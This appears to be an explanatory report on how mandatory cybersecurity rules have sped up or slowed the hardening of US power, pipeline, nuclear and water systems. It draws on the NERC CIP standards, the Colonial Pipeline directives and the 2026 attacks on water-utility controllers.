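Binding rules have led power companies and pipelines to add protections that many skipped when they were voluntary, but the rules have usually been slow. For the main changes to the North American power standards, the last deadline falls four to nine years after the regulator's order. Pipelines got their first binding cybersecurity rule three weeks after a ransomware attack stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. It is unclear how quickly they complied, because the agency in charge had no formal system for tracking compliance.

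### From the Aurora test to the first mandatory standards

In March 2007, a team at the Idaho National Laboratory simulated a cyberattack on a diesel generator. The team's commands disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step with the current, which strained the machine enough to destroy it. The weakness became known as Aurora, and a video of the smoking generator leaked later that year, according to ASIS International's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity* (2009).

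The damage comes from ordinary switching at the wrong moment, so a software patch can't remove this weakness. Utilities can instead limit who can reach the breaker and install relays that block an out-of-step reconnection.

In 2007 the government drew up protections for the industry, but they were voluntary. By October, a congressional panel was calling for an investigation into whether utilities had applied them (Vaas, 2007, *Congress*). At a hearing the next year, Representative James Langevin complained of "the industry's halfhearted approach toward mitigation" (transcript reproduced by Mabee). Joseph McClelland, who headed the reliability office of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees the interstate grid, told lawmakers that compliance with the voluntary advisory was not sufficient (Defense Daily).

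In late 2010, more than three years after the test, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes the industry's standards, issued a stronger alert. According to Power Magazine, NERC only recommended the protections and gave owners several options, but it required a progress report every six months until they had finished. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* instead describes the alert as an order to install protections.

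A 2005 law allowed FERC to approve and enforce standards that NERC proposes. NERC submitted its first cybersecurity standards in 2006, before the Aurora test, and FERC approved eight of them on 18 January 2008 in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). Engineers call them the CIP standards. Binder (2008) counted 160 requirements in them in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*.

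The first version of the rules left utilities much room to decide how far it applied to them. It contained the phrases "reasonable business judgment" and "acceptance of risk", which FERC found problematic. It also gave utilities wide discretion over which facilities counted as critical, and a utility that identified none had little else to do. NERC proposed deleting the two phrases in May 2009, but in July McClelland (2009) told Congress that the remaining changes had no timetable.

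Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, replaced this discretion with fixed criteria that sort systems into high, medium and low impact. Large control centres are rated high impact. FERC later called Version 5 the last major revision of the standards. It became enforceable in July 2016, eight and a half years after FERC first ordered improvements.

### Where the years go

FERC can order NERC to produce a standard on a subject, but can't write the text itself. A NERC team drafts it, the industry votes on it and NERC's board adopts it. FERC then approves the standard or sends it back.

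US officials recommended monitoring traffic inside control networks after the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, almost seven years before FERC ordered a standard on it. Earlier standards concentrated on the edge of the network, so an intruder who entered with a vendor's valid login could move around inside unnoticed. The new standard requires utilities to record traffic inside the network, learn what is normal and investigate anything unusual.

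The table combines dates from FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026).

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a monitoring standard | January 2023 | – |
| NERC submits it | June 2024 | 17 |
| FERC approves it | June 2025 | 12 |
| Control centres must comply | October 2028 | 39 |
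| Other medium-impact sites must comply | October 2030 | 24 |
| Monitoring extends to access-control systems at those sites | October 2031 | 12 |

The last row comes from an extension of the standard to more systems. When FERC approved the standard, it objected that it left out the systems that control electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and door-card servers. An intruder who takes over one of these can enter the control network looking like a trusted user. FERC gave NERC twelve months to add these systems.

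Five trade associations opposed the extension and asked for a feasibility study first. They argued that utilities lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that more monitoring would produce so many false alarms that analysts would stop paying attention. FERC went ahead anyway, and the drafting went faster the second time. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), the project began in June 2025, won 87% approval in the industry's ballot in March 2026 and reached FERC on 1 July. FERC approved the text on 10 August, less than 14 months after the project began.

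But the final deadline is still more than five years after that approval, so the time utilities get to comply delays hardening more than writing the rule does. Even for the control centres, whose deadline comes first, compliance time makes up 39 of the 68 months.

Dragos, which sells monitoring software, attributes the later deadlines to how widely substations and power plants are spread out and to work that may need planned outages. A plant with one outage a year would have about six between June 2025 and October 2031. Monitoring equipment usually only copies network traffic, so installing it should disturb the process less than patching a controller. Outages probably explain only part of the delay, and shortages of trained staff and the large number of sites may matter more.

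The supply-chain standard took less time, a little over four years. It requires utilities to consider security risks when they buy control equipment and software, for instance by asking how a vendor will tell them about flaws. FERC ordered the standard in July 2016 and approved it in October 2018, and it became enforceable in October 2020, after utilities had had two years to prepare. It mostly required new purchasing procedures, which a utility can introduce without visiting a substation.

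### A decision on every patch within 35 days

NERC's standard CIP-007 sets deadlines for patching high- and medium-impact systems. A utility must evaluate newly released security patches at least once every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way, or update an existing plan.

Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a substation computer the day after the utility's monthly check. The utility may take 35 days to evaluate the patch and 35 more to act, so up to 70 days can pass. If the substation has no outage scheduled until the next spring, the utility writes a mitigation plan instead. Under that plan, it might block the vulnerable function at a firewall and schedule the patch for the outage.

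The plan needs a completion date, but the utility's senior manager for these standards, or a delegate, can approve an extension, so the rule sets no maximum time for installing a patch. That makes sense for equipment that can rarely stop, and the utility must at least make and record a decision. The owners of controllers with ten-year-old firmware may never have made such a decision. However, an unambitious plan can satisfy an auditor for years. Counting the flaws that still have only a plan after 70 days would measure hardening better than counting the utilities that comply.

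In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the regulator, FERC, approved 11 revised standards but raised concerns about another exception. Several of the standards include the phrase "per system capability", which would excuse a utility from a requirement that its equipment can't meet. The utility would apply the exception without asking first. Old controllers often lack the functions that a standard requires, so the exception would be most useful to the owners of the weakest equipment.

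### What the power standards leave out

The CIP standards apply to the bulk power system, meaning large generators and the transmission network. The law behind them excludes facilities used in local distribution, though certain distribution companies must also follow the standards. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut power at three distribution companies, so a similar attack in the United States could hit equipment that no CIP standard covers.

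Most of the systems that the standards do cover are classed as low impact and are subject to fewer requirements. FERC left these systems out when it ordered internal monitoring. One reason was that utilities didn't have to identify them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Directs NERC to Study Bulk Electric System's Internal Cybersecurity Gaps* (2023).

Each such system matters little by itself, but an attacker may reach many at once. At full output, sixty 50-megawatt wind farms produce as much power as three large nuclear reactors. NERC (2026) found that most of the control technology used to run the grid now falls outside the rules for high- and medium-impact systems. It also found that commands and measurements often travel unencrypted over lines leased from telecom companies, in old protocols such as Modbus. A vice president of NERC told the American Public Power Association that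 the industry's operating environment is changing faster than the standards.

NERC and FERC are slowly extending the rules to these smaller systems. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes new controls on vendors' remote access to low-impact systems, which FERC approved in March 2023. They were due to apply from 2026, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. FERC approved a further standard in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). This standard, which follows an October 2022 NERC review, requires utilities to authenticate every remote user, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic.

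Two members of the public objected that this standard was incomplete. One, Tammer Haddad, pointed out that it requires utilities to detect an intruder but not to respond, which could leave the intruder in place. FERC replied that utilities must already have a plan for responding to incidents, and that NERC was working on better guidance. Haddad also wanted a federal task force to help small utilities, but FERC declined to recommend one because it was outside the scope of the rule. His point about response seems right for small companies, because an alarm at an unstaffed wind farm helps only if someone elsewhere is ready to act on it.

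### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped

Until 2021, US pipelines had only voluntary guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined TSA's pipeline security programme in 2018. According to Steptoe's *GAO Issues Report Critical of TSA Pipeline Security Program*, 34 of the 100 largest pipeline systems had avoided TSA's scrutiny by reporting that they had no critical facilities. The GAO blamed this partly on vague definitions, a weakness the first power standards shared.

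Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the north-east. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer on the company's office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had copied data and encrypted computers there. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee a month later that the attackers had used an old VPN account that was no longer supposed to be in use. The account required only a password.

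By about 6:10 a.m., Colonial's own staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline because they feared that the malware would spread to the control systems. The company also disconnected some of the systems that monitor and control the pipeline so that the attackers could not compromise them, according to GAO (2021).

The next day, Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million. The company began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May. By then, many filling stations in the south-east had run out of fuel. The pipeline supplies roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*.

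The shutdown was probably a reasonable precaution, since Colonial could not yet know how far the attackers had got. An operator that is unsure whether its office and control networks are properly separated may have to shut down even if the attackers haven't touched a controller. Having tested that separation may let it keep fuel moving while it investigates.

### Emergency directives and a missing permanent rule

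TSA issued its first binding directive on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and, within 30 days, compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July required them to install protections. TSA could act quickly because the law lets it issue urgent security directives without first asking for public comment. A government board has to ratify such directives, and TSA has renewed the pipeline directives roughly once a year.

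The second directive set detailed technical requirements with fixed deadlines. According to The Record, operators objected that rules designed for office computers didn't suit control systems, and TSA had to make the requirements more flexible.

The July 2022 version sets out the results operators must achieve. They must divide their networks so that the control systems can keep running safely if the office network is compromised, which directly addresses the problem at Colonial. They must also control access, monitor for intrusions and reduce the risk from unpatched software. Each operator writes a plan to meet these requirements, and TSA approves the plan and inspects the company against it.

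This lets operators choose protections that suit each pipeline, but it makes operators harder to compare because each company has its own plan. When TSA renewed the directive in 2023, it added requirements for operators to test at least two objectives of their incident response plan every year and assess at least 30% of their security measures on a set schedule, according to Dragos (2023). TSA can also require an operator to add systems to its list of critical ones, which closes the gap the GAO found in 2018.

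How quickly TSA issued its directives is little indication of how quickly operators hardened their systems. In September 2023, the inspector general of TSA's parent department reported that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time (DHS OIG, 2023). HSToday adds that TSA had no formal system for tracking compliance and could not easily tell the auditors which requirements of the second directive remained unresolved. More than two years after the order, no one could reliably determine how long operators took to comply.

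The inspector general's first recommendation was to complete a permanent rule. TSA proposed one for pipelines and railways in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack, but had apparently not finished it by early 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*, the agency was then seeking approval to keep collecting the temporary directives' paperwork for another three years. Such approvals commonly last that long, so the request doesn't mean that TSA expects to need the full three years. The second directive still requires network separation, access control and monitoring in the latest version described by Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

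The law on reporting cyberattacks has moved just as slowly. Congress passed it in March 2022. It will require companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but this duty requires no change to any control system. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the final rule was still under review at the White House on 1 October 2026 and is expected to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed.

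### Nuclear plants and the European rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a binding cybersecurity rule for nuclear power plants in March 2009. Plants had until the end of 2012 to finish the most urgent steps, such as controlling removable drives and placing one-way gateways between their important control systems and less secure networks. They then had to assess each important digital device against a long list of security controls. Most plants had until about the end of 2017 to complete the full programme.

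The table compares this with the power standards.

| Rule | Regulator's order | Deadline | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: version 5 | January 2008 | July 2016 | 8.5 |
| Power: supply chain | July 2016 | October 2020 | 4.2 |
| Power: internal monitoring, control centres | January 2023 | October 2028 | 5.7 |
| Power: internal monitoring, last systems | January 2023 | October 2031 | 8.7 |
| Nuclear: most urgent steps | March 2009 | December 2012 | 3.8 |
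| Nuclear: full programme | March 2009 | December 2017 | 8.8 |

The nuclear times start from the finished rule, while the power times include the years spent writing the standard, so nuclear operators had longer to comply, compared with power companies, than these figures suggest. Power companies, for example, had about 2.6 years to prepare for version 5 after FERC approved it. The extra time for nuclear operators is a little surprising, because the NRC had only about 100 reactors to oversee and keeps inspectors at every plant. But the nuclear programme was more thorough, and the NRC made operators block the easiest routes into the plant first, five years before the final deadline. Stuxnet, which could arrive on a removable drive, became public while plants were working on these early steps.

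Having two regulators also left a gap. The CIP standards exempted facilities regulated by the NRC, but the NRC's rules at the time did not cover all the equipment inside a nuclear plant. FERC therefore clarified that the CIP standards covered the rest, known as the balance of plant.

The European Union regulates both operators and manufacturers. Its NIS2 directive, which covers energy, transport, water and other essential services, entered into force in January 2023 and gave member states until 17 October 2024 to turn it into national law. That November, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, regulates the makers of digital products, including PLCs. From 11 September 2026, it requires them to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from 11 December 2027, new products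 must meet its security requirements. The act doesn't make owners replace controllers they already have. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, half of those installed before the security requirements apply will still be running at the end of 2037.

### Do the rules produce security or paperwork?

The best evidence for binding rules comes from a survey by Senator Markey's office that asked the same utilities about voluntary and mandatory measures. Only 21% of investor-owned utilities said they had followed the voluntary measures against Stuxnet, compared with 44% of municipal and cooperative utilities and 62.5% of federal ones. The survey contrasts these rates with the utilities' compliance with mandatory measures. The utilities reported on themselves and some didn't answer, but they had little reason to understate their voluntary efforts, so the 21% is probably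 not too low. The response to Aurora followed the same pattern.

This shows that rules change what companies do, but not that they prevent damage. In Christopher's (2025) survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts. He attributes the difference to the discipline that regulation imposes, such as listing critical systems and checking that protections work.

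The difference is large but rests on few organisations. About 21.5% of the organisations had an incident in the past year, which is around 71 if there were 330 in total. Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* reports that 58% of the organisations are subject to mandatory rules. If both groups had incidents at the same rate, the comparison is between about 41 regulated organisations and 30 others. Only four in ten incidents disrupted operations, so a few severe cases could change the result. Regulated companies also tend to be larger, and Christopher notes that smaller operators lag behind, so the regulated companies might have suffered less damage even without the rules.

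Dragos also reports that 72% of organisations increased spending on logging, monitoring and detection because of regulation. That fits the view that rules speed up hardening, though Dragos sponsored the survey and sells the equipment this spending buys.

Some evidence also supports the criticism that rules produce paperwork. FERC says that auditors rely on a company's own documents to decide whether it complies, and those documents may be in good order even if the firewall they describe is badly configured. FERC expects a small company to spend $33,938 over three years on the new low-impact standard, including $14,938 (44%) on paperwork. At a wind farm operator with one security engineer, that paperwork would take 154 hours, or nearly four weeks of the engineer's time.

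On average, the burden is smaller than the complaint suggests. FERC estimates that paperwork for all the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk. Divided among 1,492 companies, that is 559 hours each, or less than a third of one full-time job. TSA's estimate for pipelines works out at about 800 hours per operator. A large utility can easily spare that much staff time. The burden varies widely between companies, however, and the estimates exclude the cost of the protections themselves.

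Paperwork is a greater problem if companies stop at what the auditor checks. Speakers at an industry workshop in 2026 warned that complying with the CIP standards is not enough for security (RTO Insider, 2026). According to NERC's own review, utilities still have gaps in basics such as knowing what equipment they have and patching it, 18 years after FERC approved the first standards. Some of these gaps are in low-impact systems, where the rules require little, so they partly support the case for wider rules. NERC wants to widen the rules on logins by requiring a second login step for all interactive remote access.

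Incident reports can't show whether the rules have worked. NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident under its reporting standard in 2025. That could mean that the standards keep attackers out, that few incidents meet the definition, or that utilities don't notice intruders, since they don't yet have to monitor traffic inside their networks. Dragos reports that VOLTZITE has had continued access to US electric networks, which makes it harder to believe that the standards keep attackers out.

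Mandatory rules have probably made large power companies more secure than voluntary advice would have. The benefit for pipelines is plausible but poorly documented. Regulators could learn more by testing protections than by reading about them. For instance, an inspector could ask a pipeline operator to disconnect its office network for a day and show that fuel keeps flowing safely. The test would either provide good evidence that the operator could keep operating through an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline or show what it needed to fix.

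## Why have water systems lagged behind?

Most US water utilities are too small to employ a security specialist, and federal law doesn't require the larger ones to fix the weaknesses they find. In July 2026, attackers disrupted water systems in several states through controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. Hackers linked to Iran had attacked a Pennsylvania utility through a controller exposed in the same way in 2023, and federal agencies had warned about such controllers again in April 2026.

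### Many small utilities and a few large ones

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) puts the number of US public water systems at nearly 144,000, while GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) puts it at about 153,000. A system counts if it has at least 15 connections or regularly serves at least 25 people, so the totals include campsites and petrol stations with their own water supply. About 49,500 are community systems, which supply the same homes all year. There are also about 16,500 public wastewater treatment plants.

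The table combines the Congressional Research Service's figures on community water systems with the systems' duties under federal law. The middle row is the total minus the other two rows.

| People served | Share of community systems | Share of customers | Must assess security risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 or fewer | 81% | 7% | No |
| 3,301 to 9,999 | Just over 9% | 9% | Yes |
| 10,000 or more | Under 10% | 84% | Yes |

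By these figures, the average system in the top row serves about 570 people, and the average one in the bottom row serves at least 55,000. Securing the largest 5,000 or so utilities would protect most Americans' water supply but leave nine in ten utilities no safer. The share of utilities that have hardened their systems is therefore a poor measure of how many people are protected.

Philip Stupak, a former White House cybersecurity official, told a conference in October that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors (MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026). In some areas, one operator runs several small systems, and officials told GAO that automation is essential there.

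Suppose an operator looks after pumps in five villages, and each leg of the round trip takes half an hour. Visiting every pump each day takes two and a half hours of driving, almost a third of the working day. A modem on each PLC can save that driving, but an operator who unplugged the modems for security would have to start driving again unless they had a safer form of remote access.

Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said he has deliberately kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise (NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026)). An attacker abroad has no way to reach the pumps at a utility like his, even though it may look outdated.

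### What federal law asks of a water utility

Since 2002, community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess the risks to their supply. The America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 revised this duty. A utility must now consider the security of its computers and automated systems, write an emergency response plan and review its assessment every five years. It must certify that it has done so to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water.

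However, GAO points out that the law doesn't require anyone at the EPA or in state government to read the assessment, and it doesn't require the utility to carry out the response plan. A utility could record that a PLC is open to the internet, certify the assessment and leave the PLC online for another five years. Wastewater plants don't have to do an assessment at all.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to go further without a new law. It issued a memorandum requiring states to check the security of operational technology when they inspect drinking water systems, which they already do every three years. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026). The challengers argued that the EPA had not followed the procedure for making rules and had exceeded its powers. The EPA withdrew the memorandum that October.

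If the memorandum had remained in force, states could have completed a full round of inspections by March 2026, four months before the July attacks. Inspectors would probably have found some of the exposed controllers. They might have missed others, because some utilities have modems that aren't in any records, and critics doubt that water inspectors know enough about cybersecurity.

Larger utilities have struggled to comply even with the 2018 law. The EPA reported in 2024 that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements. The agency may have chosen to inspect utilities it already had doubts about, so the rate among all utilities could be lower. The same year, the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them (9%), which together supply about 26.6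 million people.

The violation rate doesn't directly measure network security, because a utility can break the law just by failing to complete an assessment, and completing one doesn't rule out serious flaws. The 9% is the better guide to actual weaknesses, but it covers only big utilities.

The EPA has since acknowledged significant limits in its authority over wastewater plants and small drinking water systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO's testimony to Congress in May (Hinchman, 2026). The first version of the EPA's plan for managing the sector's risks, from January 2025, also described success only in broad, qualitative terms, so it provides no baseline for measuring how quickly utilities improve.

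### From Aliquippa to the warning of April 2026

In November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, attacked the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attackers took over equipment with some Israeli-made components and made it display anti-Israel messages. Workers had to stop pumping at one station for a time and run the system by hand.

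The attack on Aliquippa's water system was part of a wider campaign against PLCs made by Unitronics. The PLCs should not have been reachable from the internet, and the attackers got in using default passwords that owners could have changed in minutes.

The campaign compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, according to FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers also replaced the controllers' programs with malicious ones, which the agencies report were still turning up in 2026, more than two years later. Changing the password doesn't remove a malicious program, so the owner also has to load a clean copy of the original, which a small utility may need a contractor to do.

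The agencies first published this advisory on 7 April 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. They warned that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting Rockwell controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. On 22 July they expanded the advisory to cover Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers, including the Siemens S7-1200.

Besides defacing screens, this group connected to poorly configured PLCs using the manufacturers' own programming software, so it didn't necessarily need to exploit a software flaw. At one victim, the group loaded a program that kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some of the group's changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, which could leave an operator unaware that anything was wrong.

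The agencies told owners to take PLCs off the public internet and put them behind a gateway and firewall. Sixteen weeks passed between the first advisory and the July attacks, which is too little time for most utilities to replace their controllers. But they can usually unplug a modem without an outage, because the pump can often keep running without it.

### The attacks of July 2026

On a Monday in late July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the city's treatment plant wasn't working. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank while crews investigated. Once workers took manual control of the pump, they restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to NPR.

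Attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026). Maple Plain, Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a short boil-water notice after a pumping station failed overnight. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a stopped pump can be a health risk even if nobody tampers with the treatment chemicals. State officials said the incidents did not compromise drinking water quality.

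The attackers targeted two Rockwell controllers, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Many exposed MicroLogix 1400s run outdated firmware, but the alert mentions no software flaw. The attackers reached the controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and turned on password protection, which suggests that some owners had not been using it. These changes left utilities unable to monitor or control the connected equipment. A firewall that admitted only known computers probably would have prevented this, but a firmware update probably would not have.

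The reported scale grew over the following weeks. The FBI and EPA knew of at least seven affected states on 30 July, and CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reported a dozen or more a week later. On 21 August, CISA said the attackers had targeted "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector, as quoted in CPO Magazine. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports these as utilities, but they could also be individual control systems, and one utility may own several.

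Robert M. Lee of Dragos told NPR that he couldn't recall another attack that affected operations at so many targets at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector. Even so, 100 utilities would be about 0.2% of the country's community water systems.

Many of the victims had similar equipment. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that their controllers commonly connected directly to a cellular modem, and that many had no firewall or gateway in between. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. When a contractor installs the same unprotected modem in twenty towns, attackers can use the same method against all of them.

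CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes. It advised even utilities with mature security programmes to check their connections, because operators, vendors or installers may have added modems without documenting them. A utility that scans only its known internet addresses would miss such a modem.

Utilities often restored water faster than they restored the controls. CISA reported "sustained manual operations" at some utilities, and Rockwell published instructions for owners locked out of a MicroLogix 1400 by an unknown password. Braham had a full tank and a pump its workers could run by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, as it had in Ukraine, and on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it.

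### How firmly do the attacks point to Iran?

Iran is the most likely culprit, but by mid-August the US government had not formally blamed it. The FBI and EPA alert does not name a country. Officials told reporters that they suspected hackers backed by Iran. Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reported that the United States had not yet verified this. A cybersecurity expert told NPR anonymously that intelligence linked the attacks to the Revolutionary Guards. Neither Iran's government nor its best-known hacking groups claimed responsibility.

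In August, however, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), published by a Washington think tank, attributed the attacks outright to Iran and said they had taken months to prepare.

The timing and the choice of exposed PLCs match the campaign described in the April advisory, which the agencies do attribute to an Iranian-affiliated group. But the advisory lists other Rockwell models, and the agencies last updated it days before the July attacks, so it can't establish who carried them out. The July attackers also mostly locked operators out, while the earlier group stole and rewrote PLC programs. However, at least one July victim found altered programs at several of its sites, which makes the two campaigns look more alike.

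Who was responsible makes little difference to a utility deciding what to fix, because a criminal or a teenager could do the same damage to any controller that accepts changes from anyone on the internet. Attribution matters more for predicting the next attack. If Iran was responsible, the threat may rise and fall with the war, but a PLC left online during a lull would still be vulnerable.

### What has changed since July?

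CISA's August guidance explains how utilities can find their exposed devices and advises them to route remote access through a gateway, firewall or VPN. It came less than four weeks after the attacks, but utilities are not required to follow it.

Small utilities have also gained some free help. In August, the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts, launched the Water Watch Center, which pays security companies to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise on defences. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The number of states doesn't show how many utilities have joined. Texas and the White House started a similar scheme, Project Watershed 250, on 31 August, offering utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs.

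Federal money has mostly gone to bigger systems. The EPA has announced $11.75 million in grants for ten midsize and large drinking water systems, or about $1.2 million each. That money has to cover protection against extreme weather as well as cyberattacks. The 2018 law also authorised security assistance for community systems of all sizes, but the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had not specified any money for it.

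*‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that two Senate Democrats introduced a bill on 10 August to set security standards for water utilities, and that Republicans and industry have long opposed such standards. A broader water bill, S. 4949, would renew the grants for larger systems and create new ones for wastewater plants. CISA missed its September target for publishing the rule that will require companies to report serious cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule will generally exempt small businesses, so attacks on small private utilities may still go uncounted.

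The table shows which obstacle each measure addresses.

| Measure | Progress in 2026 | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guide to finding exposed devices | Published 21 August | Lack of expertise |
| Water Watch Center | Helping utilities in 26 states by November | Lack of money and staff |
| Project Watershed 250 | Launched 31 August in Texas | Lack of money and staff |
| S. 4949 | Before Congress in August | Mainly lack of money |
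| Senate Democrats' bill | Introduced 10 August | Lack of authority and incentive |

Of these, only the Democrats' bill is meant to set standards for protecting controllers. Other federal support may shrink. The 2027 budget request would cut funding for infrastructure assessments and related security work by about 42%, and for CISA's work with infrastructure owners by about 65%, according to Hinchman. Small utilities would lose the most, since they can't easily buy such help elsewhere.

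### Is the problem money, staff, authority or incentive?

A small utility's budget limits what it can replace, because new controllers compete for funds with pipes and treatment equipment. But the weaknesses that attackers used in 2023 and July 2026 were cheap to fix. For example, the FBI and EPA recommend setting a strong password and keeping the controller's mode switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. Neither step requires new hardware. A secure gateway for remote access costs more, and grants would help most with that expense.

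Lack of staff better explains the failures that would cost little to fix. Someone has to know that a modem exists, understand why it is dangerous and find time to deal with it. CISA's regional staff told GAO that many water utilities struggle with basics such as changing default passwords. At a utility with two operators, security work competes for their time with repairing burst pipes. A contractor may also have installed the PLC years ago and kept the only copy of its program.

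Large utilities usually have specialists, yet the inspector general found serious weaknesses at 97 of them. Weak incentives are a more likely cause than a lack of expertise. A utility that breaks a drinking water standard faces enforcement, while most security improvements are voluntary. GAO found that utilities therefore spend their limited funds on meeting clean water rules first.

The risk of an attack also looks small to a utility manager. If attackers hit 100 randomly chosen community systems every year, the average utility would be hit about once in 500 years. A utility with an exposed PLC runs a much higher risk, but a manager who doesn't know about the modem that exposes it has no reason to suspect this. The town's residents also bear much of the harm when the water stops.

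Legal authority matters mainly because it can change incentives, as binding rules did for power companies. The EPA has no comparable authority over water utilities. But authority alone isn't enough, since the EPA can already enforce the duty to assess risks, and most of the utilities it inspected were still in violation. A new rule would also do little for a town that has nobody to carry it out.

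The free programmes partly test these explanations. If many rural utilities sign up and their controllers are no longer exposed, the main obstacles were a lack of money and staff. If few sign up, the problem is more likely to be a lack of incentive or awareness.

### Would rules like those for the power grid work?

Several water associations support an independent body that would write security standards under the EPA's oversight, much as NERC does for electricity under FERC. Such a body would give the industry a say in the rules, which might prevent another lawsuit like the one in 2023. But it would probably be slow. The main changes to the power standards took four to nine years from FERC's order to the last deadline. At that pace, an order issued at the start of 2027 would take full effect between about 2031 and 2036, and Congress would have to create the body first.

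The Congressional Research Service notes that an attack on the transmission grid can affect several states, whereas most water systems are separate, so a failure stays within one community. That is a fair argument against copying the power rules in full. However, shared equipment can spread damage almost as widely as a shared network. The July attacks disrupted unconnected utilities in several states because they used the same controllers and similar modems.

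Size is a better reason to treat small utilities differently. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones. This division suits the sector because utilities serving at least 10,000 people supply 84% of customers and are the most able to follow detailed rules.

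Collecting utilities' security assessments to check compliance would create a central store of known weaknesses, which would be a valuable target for attackers. A ban on connecting PLCs directly to the internet would avoid much of this risk, because regulators could scan for violations from outside. But a scan doesn't always reveal who owns a PLC. If the PLC is behind a cellular modem, the scan may show only the mobile carrier's name, and the regulator would need the carrier's help to find out which town owns it.

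## What were the fastest cases of hardening, and what made them fast?

In autumn 2024, owners took most of about 300 exposed operator screens at US water facilities off the public internet within six weeks of a report to the EPA. In the late 1990s, North American power companies checked and repaired nearly all their critical control equipment for the year 2000 date change in about 15 months. Power companies usually get years to meet a new security standard, so the slower cases don't show how fast hardening can be done. But most owners in these two fast cases didn't have to replace their controllers.

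### The year 2000 repair

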